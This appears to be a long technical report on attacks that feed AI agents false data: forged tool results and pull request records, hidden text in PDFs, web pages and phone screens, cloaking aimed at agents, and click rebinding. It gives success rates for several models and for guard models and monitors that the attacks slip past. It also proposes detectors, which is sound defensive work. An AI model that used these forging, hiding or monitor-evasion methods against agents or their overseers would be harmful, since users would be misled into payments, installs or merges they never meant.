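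In the third case, the attacker invents a check. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a written description. The attacker's description contains a fake record of the agent fetching the code, followed by a fake result that shows a harmless edit, but the real change contains a malicious script. An agent that has to review and merge the request reads the description, concludes that it has already examined the code, and moves to merge it. The same three coding agents were fooled. This attack leaves unusually clear evidence for a detector, because the software's own log contains no call that fetched the code.

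Some of the damage occurs without the agent taking any action. When Choi and colleagues connected ChatGPT and Claude to a mailbox, both misidentified the sender of a message. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's sensitive post to the channel's administrator. A safeguard that examines only risky actions would have missed these errors.

### Responses from the vendors

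OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied by the time the paper was published. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." None of the vendors seems to have announced a fix since, although a company can change a product without saying so. Choi wrote in *Agent Data Injection*, a short post on his laboratory's site, that the click attack on Claude for Chrome still worked with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using agent data injection in a real attack.

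A flaw from the following month was much easier to patch. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), software from the three companies ran tool calls without checking that a model had produced them. Amazon fixed its managed service by making the server reject tool calls that arrive from outside, and Google and Vercel also released patches. The mistake was in ordinary code, so a rule in the code could correct it. In agent data injection, the code handles the data properly but the model misreads it, so there is no faulty line to replace.

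### How often six models misread the data

Choi and colleagues measured the weakness in isolation by giving models tool replies and asking simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. Of the benchmark's 157 test cases, 112 use JSON, mostly collected from real GitHub and Google Workspace data, and 45 use synthetic page summaries in Nanobrowser's format. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

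| Model and version | Attack success rate, JSON | Attack success rate, web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and 97.8% to 100.0% of the web questions correctly. They could read both formats reasonably well, so general confusion doesn't explain the attack results.

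The web percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attacks. The gap between 33.3% and 100.0% is still too wide to put down to chance, but smaller differences in that column mean little. The larger Claude and Gemini models did better on web pages than the smaller ones, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model isn't a dependable defence. All six models have since been superseded, and Choi's post is almost the only evidence of how their successors would score.

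### The test with a working agent

An agent that misreads a field in a quiz wouldn't necessarily act on the mistake, so the researchers adapted a public benchmark called AgentDojo. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes it as testing whether agents can complete realistic tasks while their tools return malicious data. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service.

Choi and colleagues changed the tool replies from YAML to JSON, which they consider more common in real agents. They kept 96 user tasks and wrote 108 agent data injection attacks, more than half of them for the workspace. They also ran the benchmark's 935 instruction injection attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the record of tool calls, the state of the simulated accounts or the final answer showed the attacker's intended effect.

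The agent ran on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, it completed 86.5% of the ordinary tasks (its benign utility). Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, and agent data injection in 49.1%. Choi and colleagues attribute the 0.2% rate to the model's training, which teaches it to tell instructions from data. That training does not protect against agent data injection because the attack contains only false data, with no instructions to recognise.

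The comparison probably overstates the model's resistance to instruction injection. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for its attacks, whereas the 108 new ones were unfamiliar. Edelman and colleagues ran a harsher test in the benchmark's workspace, using fake message boundaries to make a planted order look like the user's. GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's task in 47.8% of cases, nearly as often as when the user really asked for it (49.8%). For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 29.7% and 28.6%. The attacker in that test could insert any text unescaped, which some real tools would prevent. Even so, the 0.2% shows resistance only to a known collection of attacks.

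### What each safeguard looked at

Adding safeguards to the GPT-5.2 agent helped unevenly.

| Safeguard | What it examines or controls | Success rate of agent data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Nothing beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | The wording of incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Whether planned actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Which steps the agent takes, from a plan made in advance | 40.7% |
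| Progent | The details of each tool call, against a policy | 22.2% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small model from Meta that filters text before the agent's main model reads it. It caught none of the 108 attacks, because it looks for wording typical of instruction injection, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions, and a fake email record contains no such demand. One more attack succeeded with the filter than without it, a difference that is almost certainly due to chance. Even among the instruction injection attempts it is designed to catch, the filter detected only 326 of 935, or 34.9%.

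AlignmentCheck, also from Meta, is a guard model that reads everything the agent has seen and checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and flagged the other 14 for human review. Only one flag identified the injected data as the cause. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, and a reviewer who finds the stated reason baseless will probably approve the action.

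AlignmentCheck can miss false data because an action based on that data can still match the user's request. If the user wants a reply sent to Alice, sending it to the address that appears to be hers fits the request. The guard model also reads the same forged record as the agent and may well misread it in the same way, so its review adds little.

Another group of defences fixes the agent's plan before the attacker can influence it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the general design, in which a trusted planner sees only the user's request and lists the tool calls the task needs. The agent reads outside content only afterwards, and a monitor allows or denies each call. IsolateGPT, the version that Choi and colleagues tested, separates the planner from the parts of the agent that carry out the steps.

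*SPA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change which tools the agent runs and in what order, from attacks on data flow, which change the values those tools receive. A fixed plan protects only the control flow. If the plan is to look up an invoice and pay it, and an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent will follow the plan and pay the attacker.

IsolateGPT reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 40.7%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the parts of the agent that handled a single narrow step paid closer attention to the format they expected. A stricter plan could also set the exact values in advance, but then the agent couldn't use anything it learned during the task. Plans may be more useful against the invented check in the pull request. A plan that always fetches the code before merging would show the real change, regardless of the description.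 The published results don't report this case separately.

Progent did best of the four. Its policies work like ordinary computer permissions but are much finer-grained, restricting the values in a tool call as well as the choice of tool. For instance, a policy might let the agent send email only to certain addresses. Even a convincing forged record then can't make the agent send email to any other address. Benign utility fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%.

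The remaining 22.2% is 24 of 108 attacks. Progent blocked an attack only if a policy covered the value the attacker had changed, and good policies are hard to write for agents with many tools. An assistant that has to answer strangers can't be restricted to a short list of addresses. Rules about tool calls also can't correct a false statement in the agent's final answer, because the agent can make one without calling a tool.

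Choi and colleagues also tested randomized identifiers, sanitization, a dual-LLM design and CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from. These defences work on the data's structure or origin rather than its wording.

### Why human approval didn't help

All three coding agents ask for approval by default before running a command, and Claude for Chrome asked before clicking. Each attack still succeeded because the prompts lacked the information the user needed to refuse.

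The click prompt in Claude for Chrome showed only that Claude wanted to click on the shop's website, without naming the element or giving a reason. A click on the purchase button therefore produced the same prompt as a click to read more of a review. Users who have turned on the "Act without asking" mode that Constantin mentions would presumably get no prompt.

Claude Code's prompt for the forged comment was more informative but in a way worse, because it contained the attacker's story. It showed the installation command accurately but described the package as the one the maintainer had suggested. The model had written that description after misreading the comment. A careful user who wondered where the command came from would have found this false explanation. The prompt for the pull request gave only the merge command and the request's number, without the code or the basis for the agent's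 verdict. The reasoning on the screen described the harmless edit that the attacker had invented.

Choi and colleagues judged the prompts by what they displayed and report no experiment with users, which limits this evidence. Some developers would surely look up an unfamiliar package before installing it. The researchers accept that a developer who rechecked the pull request outside the agent could detect the attack, but point out that doing so defeats the purpose of automated review.

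### What an approval prompt would have to show

An approval prompt can protect the user from a deceived model only if the facts it shows come from a source other than the model. In all three cases the agent's software had the right information, or could easily have fetched it, but didn't show it to the user.

When the agent asks to click something, the software's private map already links the identifier to the real element, so the approval prompt could show that element's own label instead of the model's description of it. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews would then have good reason to refuse a request to press "Buy Now". This works only if the attacker controls just a review or a comment, because an attacker who controls the whole page can put a false label on the button.

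An approval prompt for a command would have to name the account that posted the command. GitHub's reply stores each comment's author in a separate field, which a parser reads correctly however the comment is worded. Simple code could search the replies for the command and show the real author next to it in the prompt. The search would miss a command that the model had reworded, but the prompt could at least show that no source was found.

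Before a merge, the user needs to see either the actual code change or a warning that the agent never fetched it. The software can determine which to show from its list of completed calls.

The prompt can still include the model's own explanation as long as it is clearly separate from these facts, since a mismatch between the two is a warning sign. Someone who approves dozens of routine steps a day won't study the details of each one, so prompts like these are better reserved for payments, installations, merges and other steps that are hard to undo.

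### Whether filters could learn to catch it

Prompt Guard's score of 0 out of 108 reflects what it was trained to detect, and doesn't prove that text filters can never detect this attack. Choi and colleagues suggest training filters on fake tool results and forged metadata, and telling guard models to check how the agent has interpreted its data as well as what it plans to do. They have released their benchmarks, which can be used for training. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, already has categories for text that imitates trusted structure and for counterfeit tool results.

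Filtering for particular characters would achieve little, because many substitutes also worked. Checking for the content of a forgery may work better. The most successful attacks imitated a complete record, which needs the right field names or element identifiers, so a filter that knows the tool's format could look for these in fields where strangers can write. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and it would certainly cause false alarms on GitHub, where honest users paste program output and structured data into bug reports every day.

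Training against one kind of forgery may also do little against another. Edelman and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, meaning text that sounded like another speaker, and a separate version to resist fake message markers. Each version did very well on new examples of the attack it was trained on. Training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave very little against fake markers. Similarly, detectors trained only on misleading content did worst at catching attacks that also used fake markers.

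The detector that did best in their study was trained without examples of attacks. It is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is treating text as a tool's output. The software records the true source of each message, so the probe can raise an alarm when the model treats a message as coming from a different source. But a fake email inside a real email is still tool output, and the model treats it as tool output, so this probe would not raise an alarm. It also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

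The same principle could apply inside a tool reply. A parser knows how many emails a reply contains and who sent each one, so a checker could ask the model the same things and compare the answers. Edelman and colleagues tried a similar check, asking models who had written each part of a conversation. The check identified the attacks that had fooled the model, until the attacker added a line telling the model how to answer. Then one model misattributed almost none of the planted text and another only 25%, so most of the attacks escaped detection. The extra questions were also slow and expensive.

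Buyers should ask what kind of attack a filter was tested on to get its advertised score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that every attacker goal in the original AgentDojo is an action, and the paper's second set of attacks also consists of instructions. A filter could score perfectly on both without ever being tested on a forged sender.

A filter that recognised every fake record would still miss some environmental deception. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email that gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent saves the address in its long-term memory, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across the agents they tested, planted content of this general kind entered memory about 98% of the time and affected later behaviour about 60% of the time. The attacker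 needs no counterfeit fields or imitation punctuation, because the false address is an ordinary claim in the body of the email, where the sender can write anything.

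## Compare what the agent receives with what a person would see

Another way to detect these attacks is to check whether a person looking at the same page, document or screen could read the text the agent receives. Text that reaches only the agent is suspicious whatever it says, so this check can catch false data that a text filter trained on commands would miss.

### The procedure

The comparison takes five steps:

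1. Save exactly what the agent's model received, after any conversion or summarising.
2. Render the same page, document or screen as a person's device would display it.
3. Extract the visible text from that picture with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images.
4. Align each piece of the agent's text with the place where it should appear in the picture.
5. Flag any text that appears only in the agent's version.

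The first step matters because programs can extract different text from the same file. The common extraction program pdftotext skips text outside the outer boundary of a PDF page, but *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that ChatGPT still read it. A checker built on pdftotext would miss this text and pass the document.

A detector has to compare each piece of text with what is visible at the same place in the document. A paper about hidden commands might quote one openly on page 2 and conceal the same words on page 9, and a search of the whole document would match the concealed copy to the visible one. Murray's tool avoids this by cropping the smallest area around each block of text and running OCR on that area alone.

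### Hidden text in PDFs

An attacker can hide text in a PDF by matching its colour to the background, making it too small to read, covering it with an image, putting it on a layer that is switched off, or using a drawing mode that makes letters invisible. A malicious font can also display different letters from the ones stored in the file. A checker that looks for each trick separately will miss tricks it wasn't built to find, but comparing the text the agent receives with the rendered page works for any trick that leaves the text unreadable to a person.

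PhantomLint, Murray's open-source tool, checks PDFs and web pages. It first looks for text that resembles any of ten stock phrases, such as requests for a positive review, and then runs the OCR comparison only on those passages. It found the hidden text in all 26 synthetic documents that Murray built to cover the known ways of hiding text.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) use a detector that combines the extracted text with traces in the file's structure, including off-page coordinates, white text and tiny fonts, but doesn't compare the text with a picture of the page. They also ran PromptGuard, Meta's text filter, on the text after extraction had removed the evidence about colour and position.

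| Detector | Test material | False alarms | Hidden instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 3,257 papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference | 3 (0.092%) | Not measured |
| PhantomLint | 119 real documents, 113 with hidden instructions | 0 of 6 | 0 of 113 |
| CrackedPDFs detector | 2,919 synthetic one-page PDFs, 973 with hidden instructions | 78 of 1,946 (4.0%) | 2 of 973 (0.2%) |
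| PromptGuard, text only | The same synthetic PDFs | Not given as a count | About 75% |

PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents shows only that it can find concealed text with familiar wording. Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for phrases known from earlier hidden prompts, and some of those phrases closely resemble ones on the tool's own list. The conference papers give a useful false alarm rate but no miss rate, because nobody checked them all by hand.

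All 78 false alarms in *CrackedPDFs* seem to have fallen on harmless look-alikes made from the same documents as the injected files, and none on the untouched originals. The detector made 80 errors on the full test, and its 95.9% accuracy on a balanced set of 973 injected files and 973 look-alikes also works out at 80 errors. That would mean it wrongly flagged about 8% of the look-alikes. It may do worse on real collections, which contain many PDFs altered by odd software. It also generalised poorly to some kinds of hiding. When messages were concealed as acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

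Neither tool, as tested, would reliably find a concealed bank account number. PhantomLint would skip the number at the first stage because it doesn't resemble any of the stock phrases, and *CrackedPDFs* contains only hidden instructions. Removing PhantomLint's first stage would fix this in principle, but every OCR mistake could then raise an alarm. All three of its false alarms came from such mistakes, two on non-English letters and one on deliberately small print. One compromise is to compare only the values an agent might act on, such as account numbers, amounts, addresses and links. Nobody seems to have published error rates for this approach.

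Speed is another constraint. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, running OCR only on suspicious passages. That is fast enough to check a batch of submissions overnight, but an agent that reads documents while its user waits would need a faster check.

### Hidden text on web pages

A checker can do part of the comparison without OCR, because the browser has already worked out how to draw each element. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser-side component that goes through the page's text and looks up each element's computed style, meaning the final values the browser uses for properties such as opacity, font size and stacking order. This takes much less computation than reading text from an image. The prototype would miss white text on a white background because it doesn't calculate colour contrast. It would also miss a malicious font, because the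 font's style values look normal. In Murray's test, OCR caught a malicious font that drew every character as a blank.

Legitimate web pages also contain a lot of hidden text. Closed menus, collapsed answers and error messages that haven't been triggered are all in the page from the start. The accessibility tree adds labels that are supposed to differ from what is on the screen. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that snapshots of the tree may not record that one element covers another, so an agent can click on something behind an open dialog. A strict comparison would flag the covered element even though no attacker is involved.

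An alarm for every hidden element would therefore be useless on most sites. The checker could instead record which text was hidden and raise an alarm only when the agent's next action depends on it. For example, a collapsed answer about delivery times would rarely raise an alarm when the agent makes a payment, because it rarely affects where the money goes.

Giving the model both the screenshot and the accessibility tree may not be enough for it to notice a conflict between them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a simulated calendar. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 attempts with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with the screenshot added, a difference well within chance. The 2025 pop-up study found some benefit from a second view, but nothing in either study made the model compare the two views.

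*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses a second model to check the first model's reading of the screenshot against the page's structure or the screenshot itself, and shows how to defeat both versions of the check. An advertiser who controls a banner's code can rewrite the structure that the checker relies on, and an attacker can tune an image until both models misread it in the same way. A deterministic comparison by ordinary software is harder to defeat, but it also depends on getting the structure from a part of the page that the attacker can't change.

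### Faint text and hidden corners on phones

An agent that works from screenshots receives the same picture that the phone draws, so comparing the agent's text with the text in that picture would find nothing. A person sees less than the picture contains, because people miss text that barely differs from its background and the phone's hardware covers some of the pixels.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested both gaps on five open-source Android agents in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (July 2026). To exploit the first gap, a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps lays almost transparent text across the screen. The researchers put the limit of human detection at about 5% opacity under normal viewing conditions, then tested whether six models could read a harmless phrase at various opacities, with 20 trials each.

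At 2% opacity, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the phrase in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and the small AutoGLM-Phone in 18. At 8% and above, every model read it in every trial. These figures measure how often the models read the text, not how often an agent would act on it, which depends on what the text says.

The second gap comes from the shape of the screen. A screenshot is a full rectangle, but most phones have rounded corners and a hole or notch for the camera, so the screenshot includes pixels that no user can see. For a corner of radius $R$, the width of the hidden strip at a distance $y$ from the top edge is

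$$w = R - \sqrt{R^2 - (R - y)^2}.$$

On a Google Pixel 4, $R$ is 132 pixels. Twelve pixels below the top edge of the screen, the strip is $132 - \sqrt{132^2 - 120^2} \approx 77$ pixels wide, enough for a few short words in small type. All five agents picked up text that the researchers placed in such corners.

To show the faint overlay, the malicious app needs permission to draw over other apps, which an ordinary permission tool can detect. An app that hides text inside its own window doesn't need that permission.

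### The UI desynchronization study

*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, November 2026) studies an app of that second kind. The paper calls the gap between what a user and an agent perceive in the same interface "UI desynchronization". The attacker in the study publishes an altered app whose misleading content never changes, without knowing what users will ask for. The app doesn't need to detect when an agent is using it.

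For agents that read text, the altered app contained controls about a millimetre across, far too small to tap on purpose, and accessibility labels that described working buttons as unavailable. For agents that use screenshots, it placed a decoy button behind the camera and faint text in the status bar. The decoy did nothing harmful, and an attack succeeded if the agent selected it.

Li and colleagues tested 546 tasks in 13 open-source apps, with five agent frameworks and three models (Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and the small Gemma 4 E4B). In the static test, they altered only the text or image that the agent received, and the agent chose the decoy as its first action in 77.4% of tasks on average. In the dynamic test, they built the changes into working apps and gave the agent five steps. The agent was misled in 67.2% of cases on average, ranging from 33.3% to 98.5% across set-ups. AppAgent, which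 used only screenshots, chose the decoy in 56.2% to 84.2% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task.

These results are much stronger than those of the reading test because the agents acted on what they read. But the attacker had tuned the wording to each agent and app beforehand, using tasks similar to those in the evaluation. With untuned wording, single false claims that the app wasn't ready for use misled agents 42.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for claims that recommended the decoy. A detector with limited capacity could therefore prioritize hidden text that describes the state of the app.

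Li and colleagues found that more reasoning made an agent easier to mislead. They ran the text-only agent AutoDroid on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning. On tasks that the apps supported, the dynamic misleading rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest level to 56.7%, 72.1% and finally 79.1%. They suggest that an agent that reasons for longer returns to the false information several times and uses it as evidence each time. The test covered one agent on one model and used altered labels rather than faint text, but it gives no reason to expect that more reasoning alone will help a model detect the deception.

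People noticed even less. None of the 195 participants, 186 of whom answered a questionnaire about screenshots and nine of whom used the app on their own phones, mentioned the faint text before the researchers pointed it out. Once told where to look, 37.1% of the questionnaire group still couldn't see it, and another 21.5% or so could see it only after raising the brightness or zooming in. The remaining 40% or so could presumably see it without doing either, so many people had missed text that was visible to them. An approval prompt that shows the user the current screen would therefore be poor protection against this attack.

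### A worked example with a contrast threshold

Li and colleagues set their faint text 12 levels away from its background in each of red, green and blue, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On a white page, where all three are at 255, the text is grey, with all three at 243.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main standard for readable web pages, define contrast as

$$C = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05},$$

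where $L_1$ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. For all but the darkest greys, a grey at level $g$ has

$$L = \left(\frac{g/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}.$$

At level 243, $L$ is about 0.896, so the contrast with white is $1.05 / 0.946$, or about 1.11 to 1. The guidelines' minimum for ordinary text is 4.5 to 1. The table gives the same calculation for other greys on white, and any opacity it mentions is for black text.

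| Text on a white background | Grey level | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay at 2% opacity | 250 | 1.04 to 1 |
| Faint text, 12 levels from white | 243 | 1.11 to 1 |
| Overlay at 20% opacity | 204 | 1.61 to 1 |
| Light grey hint in an empty form field | 169 | 2.35 to 1 |
| Lightest grey that meets the minimum | 118 | 4.54 to 1 |

A threshold of 4.5 easily catches both attacks. It also flags hints in form fields, greyed-out buttons, watermarks, many logos and the small print on badly designed pages. The guidelines exempt disabled controls, logos and pure decoration from the minimum, so an honest, compliant page can still be flagged.

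Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would avoid flagging most of these elements and still catch text at 1.11 to 1. But it would miss text at 20% opacity, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues consider inconspicuous at a brief glance. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the text's contrast just above it. Neither phone study measured the contrast at which people start to notice text unprompted, so any cut-off is partly a guess.

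The calculation also assumes that the checker has found the text. The browser can supply the colours on a web page, but a screenshot contains only pixels, and OCR can detect text that is too faint for a person to see. Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read text at level 254 on white, a difference of one level, so he blurs low-contrast areas before running it. A checker could apply the same idea to screenshots by running OCR on both the original image and a blurred copy. A person has probably missed any text that OCR finds only in the original. Blurring would also remove legitimate small print, so this method needs its own false alarm test.

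Some text escapes any search based on brightness. In a study of tampered screenshot files, Zhang, Xie and colleagues changed an image's colour but not its brightness. People saw a plain white square where the models recognised an app's icon. A checker has to examine the colour channels separately to find such a change.

### Masking, contrast enhancement and downsampling

Both phone studies suggest ways to clean the screenshot before the model receives it, but neither reports how well they work.

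Masking blacks out the corners and the camera area. This is easy on newer versions of Android, which give software the exact geometry, and it removes nothing users could have seen. However, the mask must match the particular phone and its orientation, and it does nothing about faint text elsewhere on the screen. Zhang, Xie and colleagues call it a workaround for a hardware problem. Checking the masked areas for buttons or lines of text might be more useful than blacking them out. Photos and videos often extend under the camera, but an app has little legitimate reason to put either of these there, so alarms should be fairly rare.

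Contrast enhancement exaggerates small differences in brightness. Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend it as partial protection because they argue that it will make faint text either visible or washed out. If the enhanced image goes to an agent that nobody is watching, however, the hidden text may only become easier for the model to read. It is safer to give the enhanced copy to the checker, run OCR on it and compare the result with the ordinary view. This adds work at every step of the agent's run, and the enhancement also brings out watermarks, background textures and compression noise.

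Downsampling shrinks the image so that fine, faint detail disappears. Li and colleagues noticed in their logs that small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored the faint text, perhaps because they compress images more heavily. They warn that downsampling may also make an agent complete fewer ordinary tasks, since it blurs small print and icons. Their results don't isolate the effect of compression. They left out Gemma's runs on the screenshot-only agent because it completed just 4.2% of tasks without any attack. The other small model, AutoGLM-Phone, read text at 2% opacity 18 times out of 20, so using a small model isn't a safeguard by itself. An attacker can also use larger letters, which remain legible after downsampling.

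### Cloaking by agent fingerprint

All of these checks examine content the agent has received. Detecting cloaking also requires a copy of the page a person would see, because the site sends people a different version. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that hidden text on an ordinary page is there for a scanner to find, whereas scanning the version served to people can't reveal a cloaked page. The agent can't detect the difference either, because it has only its own version.

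A server recognises an agent from its fingerprint, the combination of traits that a visitor reveals. The simplest trait is the user agent, a line in each request that names the visitor's software. Others include the network address, properties that browser automation tools leave behind, and how the visitor moves the mouse or fills in forms.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a site that showed people normal documentation for programmers but asked agents to authenticate first with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tested the attack on the coding tool Cursor running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He reports that it worked in every case but doesn't give the number of trials.

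Cloaking can also supply false data without any instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five fictional job candidates. One candidate's site sent an embellished résumé to any visitor whose user agent named an AI service. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model received the résumés that people see, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. SPLX sells security testing for AI, and this was a single demonstration, but the method is easy to reproduce.

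The standard detection method is to fetch the page under several identities and compare the results. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) mentions an open-source auditor that requests a shop's pages under several AI user agents and compares each copy with the one an ordinary browser gets. This comparison would immediately expose SPLX's site. For phishing sites, which filter visitors more carefully, *PhishParrot* (2025) uses a language model to pick the network address and user agent most likely to reveal the hidden version.

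Changing the user agent isn't enough if the server also uses other signals to identify agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students on a test site. Several agents had similar browser traits, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from people and from each other. A classifier using these features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one. A site could wait until a visitor has scrolled or typed, then use the same signals to decide which version to send. A checker that requests the page once and leaves would never receive the version meant for agents.

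The declared identity can also be wrong. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unique codes in test pages to trace which visitor had supplied each answer. They found that xAI's service presents itself as an ordinary Mac browser. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used a similar method and found that page content reached Grok and Qwen through visitors that identified themselves as Google's crawler or as normal browsers. An auditor who tests these services under a declared AI name may therefore be testing an identity the services don't use.

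An organisation that runs its own agent can avoid most of this difficulty by saving the page from the agent's real session. It then only has to imitate a person when fetching the comparison copy, which should come from an ordinary browser and connection, preferably with some human-like scrolling.

### Why honest pages differ

Two people who open the same shop page may see different prices, adverts, languages and stock levels, because the site adapts to their location, account and history. Shops also test new designs on a random share of visitors. A simple comparison of an agent's copy with a person's would flag all these differences.

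Some page content, such as adverts, changes on every visit. To avoid flagging it, the checker fetches the page twice as the agent and twice as a person, with the same location and language settings, and flags only text that appears in both agent copies and in neither of the person's copies. This still catches text served only to AI visitors, such as a résumé written for them.

Some differences that depend on the visitor's identity are innocent. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites earlier findings that common automation tools change what websites serve. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that some sites send suspected bots a puzzle, or even misleading content, to discourage unauthorised copying. An agent that takes misleading content for fact will still misinform its user, so the checker should raise an alarm, but the person who reads it shouldn't assume that the site is attacking anyone.

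The agent's supplier can also cause differences after the page has left the server. In tests between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that none of the AI search services they studied read content that appears only through JavaScript, the code that builds parts of many pages in the browser. xAI's service also stopped reading after the first 0.5 MB. These gaps leave the agent with less text than a person would see, so a rule that flags only additional text will ignore them. Stored copies are more troublesome because an old price looks exactly like text that only the agent received. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered from versions of a page that were between 30 minutes and more than a day old. If somebody archived the page, that copy can show whether the text is just out of date.

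Fetching a page again isn't always possible or safe. Pages behind a login need the user's own session, some links work only once, and a second request could repeat an order. In these cases, the checker can still render the agent's copy and look for hidden text, but it has no independent copy with which to detect cloaking.

### False content that everyone can see

Comparing what the agent receives with what a person would see detects only differences between the two, so it misses false content that appears in both, such as visible pop-ups, forged email records and convincing fake login screens.

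The attacker can also choose to show people the same false content that the agent sees. If the candidate in SPLX's test had published her embellished résumé for everyone, the agent's copy and the human copy would have matched word for word, and someone would have had to call her former employers to find the lie.

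## Check that each action reaches the element the agent meant

An agent can read the screen correctly, choose a sensible action and still act on the wrong element. The screen may change while the model is working, an invisible layer may cover the button, or the identifier the model gives may belong to another element. To catch these faults, a detector has to examine each action just before the software delivers it.

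### The order of the checks

The checks run in the software around the agent, so they don't depend on the model noticing anything:

1. When the agent captures the screen, record which app and window are in front. Once the model has picked a target, record that element's label, role and position from the same capture.
2. Just before sending the click or keystroke, read the same facts again from the operating system or browser.
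3. Compare the two records, and check that the app in front is one the task calls for.
4. If anything differs, cancel the action, capture the screen afresh and let the model decide again.
5. After the action, check that the expected result occurred.

Slow safeguards should run before step 2. Qian and colleagues warn that safety features that make an agent reason longer also lengthen the observation-to-action gap. If a guard model takes three seconds to approve a click, the agent's view of the screen is three seconds older when the click happens. A user may take minutes to answer an approval prompt. In both cases, the software should wait for approval, then read the target again and click immediately.

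Qian and colleagues note that apps with unusual drawing engines often lack stable identifiers for their elements, which is one reason agents fall back on coordinates. For those apps, the software can instead record the window and a small image of the area around the target.

### Comparing the stated label with the real one

In the attack on page summaries, a forged "Read More" entry in a review carries the identifier of the shop's purchase button. The model's command normally contains only the identifier, so the software has no label from the model to compare with the button's actual label. Before the software can make that comparison, the developer has to change the command format so that the model also gives the label of the element it selected.

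The model then outputs a command to click "Read More", element 3. The software looks up element 3 in its private map, reads the label from the page itself and finds "Buy Now". Because the labels differ, the software cancels the click. The attacker can write a false label into the summary but can't change the label on the shop's real button.

The software can also raise a warning before the model reads the summary if two entries have the same identifier. It assigns each identifier only once, so the second entry probably came from text on the page. Choi and colleagues also fooled Google's Antigravity with forged coordinates. To detect this, the software could look up which element is at those coordinates in the browser and compare its label with the stated one.

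Choi and colleagues didn't assess a label comparison as a defence, and nobody seems to have published error rates for one. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because models shorten labels and many buttons show only an icon. The check would also miss a borrowed identifier when both labels are the same. For example, a shop's final order button might be labelled "Continue", and an attacker could give the forged entry the same label. Comparing where each button leads would help, as would asking the user before any click that completes a payment.

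### What happens in the last 80 milliseconds

Suppose an agent takes 4.18 seconds to act, the shortest average gap in the Android tests of Action Rebinding, and its software checks the target once before the click.

| Time | Event | Age of the last confirmed view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The software captures the screen | 0 s |
| 0 to 4.10 s | The model chooses an action | Rises to 4.10 s |
| 4.10 s | The software reads the target again and finds no change | Back to 0 s |
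| 4.18 s | The click arrives | 80 milliseconds |

The second reading, at 4.10 seconds, cuts the attacker's window for switching the screen from 4.18 seconds to 80 milliseconds. The software catches a switch that is still in place at that reading, and a switch after 4.18 seconds comes too late.

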